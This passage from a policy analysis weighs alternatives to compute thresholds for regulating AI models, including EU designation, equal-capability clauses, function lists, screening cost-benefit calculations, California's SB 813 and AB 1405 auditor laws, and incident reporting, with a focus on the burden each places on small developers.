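The word "baseline" could mean a light duty, such as a short set of automated tests. Independent verification at every stage sounds much more burdensome, especially for a startup that retrains its model every few weeks. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has not committed to either. His written statement promised quick action on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost.

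The expert panel's recommendations include one measure that could help small developers pay for testing, a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. The money would go to CalCompute, a public cloud service meant to widen access to AI. If the surcharge were 10%, a startup that paid an auditor $100,000 would owe an extra $10,000, and a large company that paid $5 million would owe $500,000. The startup would gain if it received more than $10,000 worth of computing in return. But computing is usually the cheap part of a serious evaluation, and CalCompute would do little to reduce the larger cost of hiring experts.

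The panel also recommended that California license auditors and consider assigning evaluations to them, so that companies would no longer choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs, according to Lost Coast Outpost. Assigning auditors would reduce that pressure and could also help startups that don't know any evaluators. It would also prevent large companies from booking all the best evaluators.

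Licensing could have the opposite effect at first, because it limits who may do the work. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September, gives the state until January 1, 2028, to certify its first independent verification organizations. If every developer needed a certified tester soon after that date, many would have to wait. A large company could rely on income from its other products during the delay, but a startup that spends $500,000 a month would lose $1.5 million in a three-month wait, three times the price of a full evaluation.

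## Ways to spare small developers without a blanket exemption

Regulators can find some dangerous models below a compute threshold without making every small developer pay for a full evaluation. The most economical way is to screen models with a short automated test and send only a few to experts, provided that startups whose models are sent on don't have to pay for the expert review alone. With a fixed threshold, however, developers know before training whether the law applies to them, and most of the alternatives make that less certain.

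### Rebuttal and designation in the EU

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider can argue that its model doesn't, and the European Commission can also place models below the threshold in this category.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, and can send its objections with the notice. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes two possible objections, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but presents no systemic risk. A startup could avoid a compliance bill of about €1 million if the Commission accepts $5,000 worth of benchmark scores as evidence that its model trails the leaders. It would save much less if it had to pay for a full evaluation to make its case.

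*Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025) suggests cheaper kinds of exemption. A developer could vouch for its own model, or an outside expert or regulator could approve it. A model could also qualify later, after people had used it for months without it contributing to the risk in question.

The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it. *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* (Better Regulation, 2024) lists criteria including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and training compute or a substitute such as estimated cost. A recital in Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act adds the number of users, the types of input and output, the model's autonomy and scalability, and the tools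 it can use. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. For models that power AI agents, the Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, though its views on agents are still preliminary.

In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts whose work includes model classification, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel can formally alert the Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk or meets the conditions for classification, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold so far, so it is unclear how it would weigh the criteria against each other.

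The public pays for the search, and a developer pays for testing only if the Commission designates its model. If the Commission designated five of 500 models below the threshold, and compliance cost €1 million for each, the average across all 500 would be €10,000, but five developers would pay the whole €5 million. The penalties could also be severe for a small company. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a startup with €5 million in annual sales could be fined up to three years' revenue.

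Designation will often come too late. The Commission can count a model's users only after release, and the panel may not notice a little-known model until it has done something impressive or harmful. The Commission could designate a model like Kimi K2, which was trained with less than a third of the threshold's compute. But Moonshot AI published the model's weights, so a test after release could warn people about a danger but not remove it.

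### Clauses for equally capable models

An early version of California's SB 1047 would also have covered a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP if its developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Developers would have had to judge this for themselves and pay for any tests that followed.

Legislators later dropped the clause. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered newly trained models only if they used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figure but not the cost minimum, which was indexed to inflation. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so lowering the compute figure below that would have had no effect.

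An equal-capability clause could catch many of the general models that a compute threshold misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists eight examples of the most capable models available in March 2025. At least three (Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 3.3) took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. All three are open-weight models, the kind that is most important to test before release.

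The clause needs a reference model, and that choice determines which developers are exempt. If the standard stays at what 10^26 FLOP could achieve in 2024, and the compute needed for that falls threefold each year, the clause would reach models trained with about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027. That could include models trained by a well-equipped university. If the standard instead rises with the best current models, universities would stay exempt, but so would developers of models as dangerous as the previous year's most capable model.

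Small developers would struggle to tell whether such a clause covered them. "Similar" performance could mean the same average score, or the same score on one worrying test. A startup that guessed wrong could break the law, so the clause would remove the certainty that makes a safe harbor valuable. Arnold and Bernardo list clarity as a quality of a good threshold, and note that developers can usually tell which side of a compute threshold they are on because totals differ by factors of ten.

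A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by naming the tests and publishing a score below which a model is exempt. Developers would then have a reason to score just under it, for example by leaving some training until after the test.

OpenAI supports "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Vague wording would do OpenAI little harm, because its leading models would meet almost any definition, but it could do much more harm to a startup with a model near the cutoff.

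### Duties based on what a model does

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone would use the model in a high-risk setting, Xinhua reports. A law could address this by attaching duties to listed functions, such as predicting which mutations help a virus evade immunity, or finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers would check their plans against the list before training, and only those who found a match would have to pay for a review.

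Such a list could cover specialized models, which none of the four existing laws covers. Suppose 5% of the 1,196 biological models in Epoch AI's catalogue had a listed function. Ten days of expert review at $3,000 a day would cost $30,000 per model, or about $1.8 million for all 60, compared with $600 million for full evaluations of the whole catalogue. Developers of the other 95% would need perhaps an hour to read the list.

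A rule should describe what the software does rather than what its makers intend. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals built MegaSyn to avoid toxic molecules, so a rule about models "intended" to design poisons would not have covered it. A rule about software that predicts toxicity would have, but it would also have covered much of the drug industry's software. Lists of functions also go out of date, so regulators may need to add to them. Arnold and Bernardo suggest limiting these additions, for example to "the most advanced models to date in at least one domain".

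A general model's intended purpose is a poor indicator of how dangerous it is. Moonshot AI built Kimi K2 for general use, and the model could still find the FreeBSD flaw. A law could instead base testing requirements on what a developer expects its model to be able to do, since large companies forecast this before an expensive training run. But this would reward developers for not making forecasts, because they would then have no expectations to act on.

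### A cheap screen for every model

By the break-even rule, a $5,000 screen with an even chance of preventing a $1 billion harm is worth its cost once the chance that a model is dangerous exceeds

p = 5,000 / (0.5 × 1,000,000,000) = 0.00001, or 0.001%

That is one model in 100,000, compared with one in 1,000 for a $500,000 evaluation.

This result flatters the screen, which prevents nothing unless someone follows up on a high score. It can also miss dangerous models and flag harmless ones. Let C be the cost of the screen, F the cost of a full evaluation, s the chance that the screen flags a dangerous model, and f the chance that it flags a harmless one. As before, H is the harm, and d is now the chance that a full evaluation of a dangerous model prevents it. Screening is worthwhile when

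p × s × d × H > C + [p × s + (1 − p) × f] × F

The left side is the expected harm prevented. The right side is the cost of the screen plus the expected cost of evaluating flagged models, whether or not they are dangerous. Solving for p gives

p > (C + f × F) / [s × d × H − (s − f) × F]

The table shows the break-even chance for screens of different quality, with C = $5,000, F = $500,000, d = 0.5 and H = $1 billion.

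| Share of dangerous models flagged | No false alarms | 5% of harmless models flagged | 20% of harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001% | 0.006% | 0.021% |
| 50% | 0.002% | 0.012% | 0.042% |
| 20% | 0.005% | 0.030% | 0.105% |

Missing half of the dangerous models doubles the break-even chance. Flagging 5% of harmless models raises it sixfold, because follow-up evaluations then add an average of $25,000 to the screen's $5,000 cost. The screen in the bottom right corner flags dangerous and harmless models equally often, so it is no better than picking models at random. It does slightly worse than a full evaluation of every model, which breaks even at 0.1%.

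A screen can be worth its cost and still be a worse choice than fully evaluating every model. A screen that flags 50% of dangerous models and 5% of harmless ones is better than no test when the chance that a model is dangerous is above 0.012%. Above about 0.19%, full evaluation of every model is better, because the expected harm from the dangerous models the screen misses becomes too great.

Suppose a regulator applies this screen to 10,000 models, one of which is dangerous. The screen would flag about 500 harmless models and have a 50% chance of flagging the dangerous one. The screens would cost $50 million and the follow-up evaluations $250 million. The program would prevent an expected $250 million in harm, about $50 million less than it cost.

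An intermediate stage could fix this. If flagged models first took a $60,000 set of agentic tests that cleared 80% of the false alarms and missed no dangerous models, the average cost would be

$5,000 + 0.05 × $60,000 + 0.01 × $500,000 = $13,000

The total for 10,000 models would fall from $300 million to $130 million, and the program would prevent more harm than it cost.

Even $5,000 is too much for the maker of one of the millions of small variants on Hugging Face. A law could let a lightly modified model use the original model's test result, or require the screen only above 10^23 FLOP, where it adds about 3% to the cost of training. The second option would exempt most specialized models, but many of those can't answer a standard set of questions anyway.

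A bigger problem is that developers who run their own screens benefit from running them badly. A startup facing a $500,000 follow-up has little reason to look for the prompts and tools that bring out its model's best performance. If careless testing cut the share of dangerous models flagged from 50% to 20%, the break-even chance would rise from 0.012% to 0.030%. An independent tester would not have this incentive, especially if someone else paid for the follow-up.

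### Certified verifiers and public testing

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about who may check AI models. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organizations and AB 1405 as a registry of AI auditors. Unlike the Illinois law, neither requires any developer to get an audit.

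Under SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers pay verifiers at market rates, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The law does not subsidize small developers, although it encourages the state to accept audits that companies have already undergone for similar requirements. The law defines an audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor might approve a startup's records without testing what its model can do.

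Earlier versions of SB 813 offered developers more in return. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025) describes a version in which certification could have helped protect them from liability. By July 2026, the bill would instead have created a state commission to write a minimum standard for compliance and a higher one for safety, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators removed the commission and both standards in August.

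The remaining reward is a modest advantage in court. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, argues in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) that companies would buy audits to defend themselves, so voluntary audits could become expected. It wanted the law to say that skipping an audit cannot by itself prove negligence. The alliance's members include OpenAI, which supported both laws.

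The alliance's concern is reasonable, particularly for startups, which can least afford a defensive audit. Without pressure to be audited, though, a voluntary system would catch few dangerous models, because developers who suspect a problem can decline to take part.

Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 will bar unregistered auditors from selling these audits and require registered ones to pay an annual fee, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated that an earlier version would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors covered this cost through their fees and each did 20 audits a year, the registry would add $2,500 to $5,000 to the price of an audit.

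The state could instead pay for the tests. With $10 million a year, it could fund 20 full evaluations or put about 770 models through the three-stage process at $13,000 each. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, recommends government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. A 0.1% levy on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $100 million, enough to put about 7,700 models through the same process. Small developers would contribute little and would no longer face a large bill for a false alarm.

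Money alone would not create enough testers. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Other governments will want the same people. Virginia enacted a licensing system for verifiers in April 2026, according to LegiList's *HB 797* (2026), and the draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. Startups could therefore wait a long time for free public testing. The law could let them release any model the state had not tested by a set deadline, but that would let some dangerous models through.

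### Incident reports from everyone

A law could also require every developer to report serious incidents but only a few to run capability tests. Arnold and Bernardo recommend a tiered system like this, in which smaller organizations file some reports but don't have to run the same evaluations. If a report took 20 hours at $100 an hour, it would cost $2,000, and a developer with no incidents would pay almost nothing.

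Incident reporting would let regulators learn about dangerous models that the compute threshold missed, and they could then designate those models or change the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues recommend it because safety rules cannot prevent every harm, and some harms become visible only once people use a model. For reporting to work this way, the law would have to cover near misses, many of which SB 53 excludes.

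Reporting can't prevent the first incident. Its value depends on whether smaller incidents usually come before a disaster, as they often do with cyberattacks. Suppose that ten minor incidents precede each disaster. If each has a 30% chance of being reported, the chance that regulators learn of at least one is

1 − 0.7^10 = 97%

At a 5% chance, it is only 40%. Developers of open-weight models would probably be closer to the lower figure, because they can't see what people do with their models. Victims, cloud companies and platforms such as Hugging Face could report incidents too. In biology there might be no warning, since an attacker's first success can cause a disaster.

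More reports also mean more work for the government. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and coauthors include how to sort incident reports among the decisions California still has to make. If every developer had to report every time a user got around a refusal, the few important reports would be hard to find.

### Comparing the designs

The costs below use the illustrative figures from this and earlier sections.

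| Design | Cost to a small developer | Missed models it would catch | Certainty about who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | None below the threshold | None | High, from a calculation before training |
| EU rebuttal and designation | None unless designated, then about €1 million | Some well-known general models, usually after release | High for weak models, low for strong ones |
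| Equal-capability clause | About $5,000 to check, and $500,000 more if covered | Many capable general models, before release | Low for models near the cutoff |
| List of functions | An hour of reading for most, $30,000 for a review | Specialized models with a listed function | High if the list is specific |
| Screen for every model | $5,000, and up to $560,000 more for the 5% flagged | General models that score well on automated tests | High for the screen, low for the follow-up |
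| The same screen, publicly funded | Staff time and possible delays | The same, with fewer lost to careless testing | The same, but a false alarm costs the developer little |
| Voluntary certified verifiers | None, or the market price of an audit | Few, because developers can decline | High in the statute, lower in a lawsuit |
| Incident reports from everyone | About $2,000 per incident | Models involved in an incident that someone notices | High if the law defines incidents clearly |
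| Full evaluation of every model | About $500,000 | Most, if the tests work | Complete |
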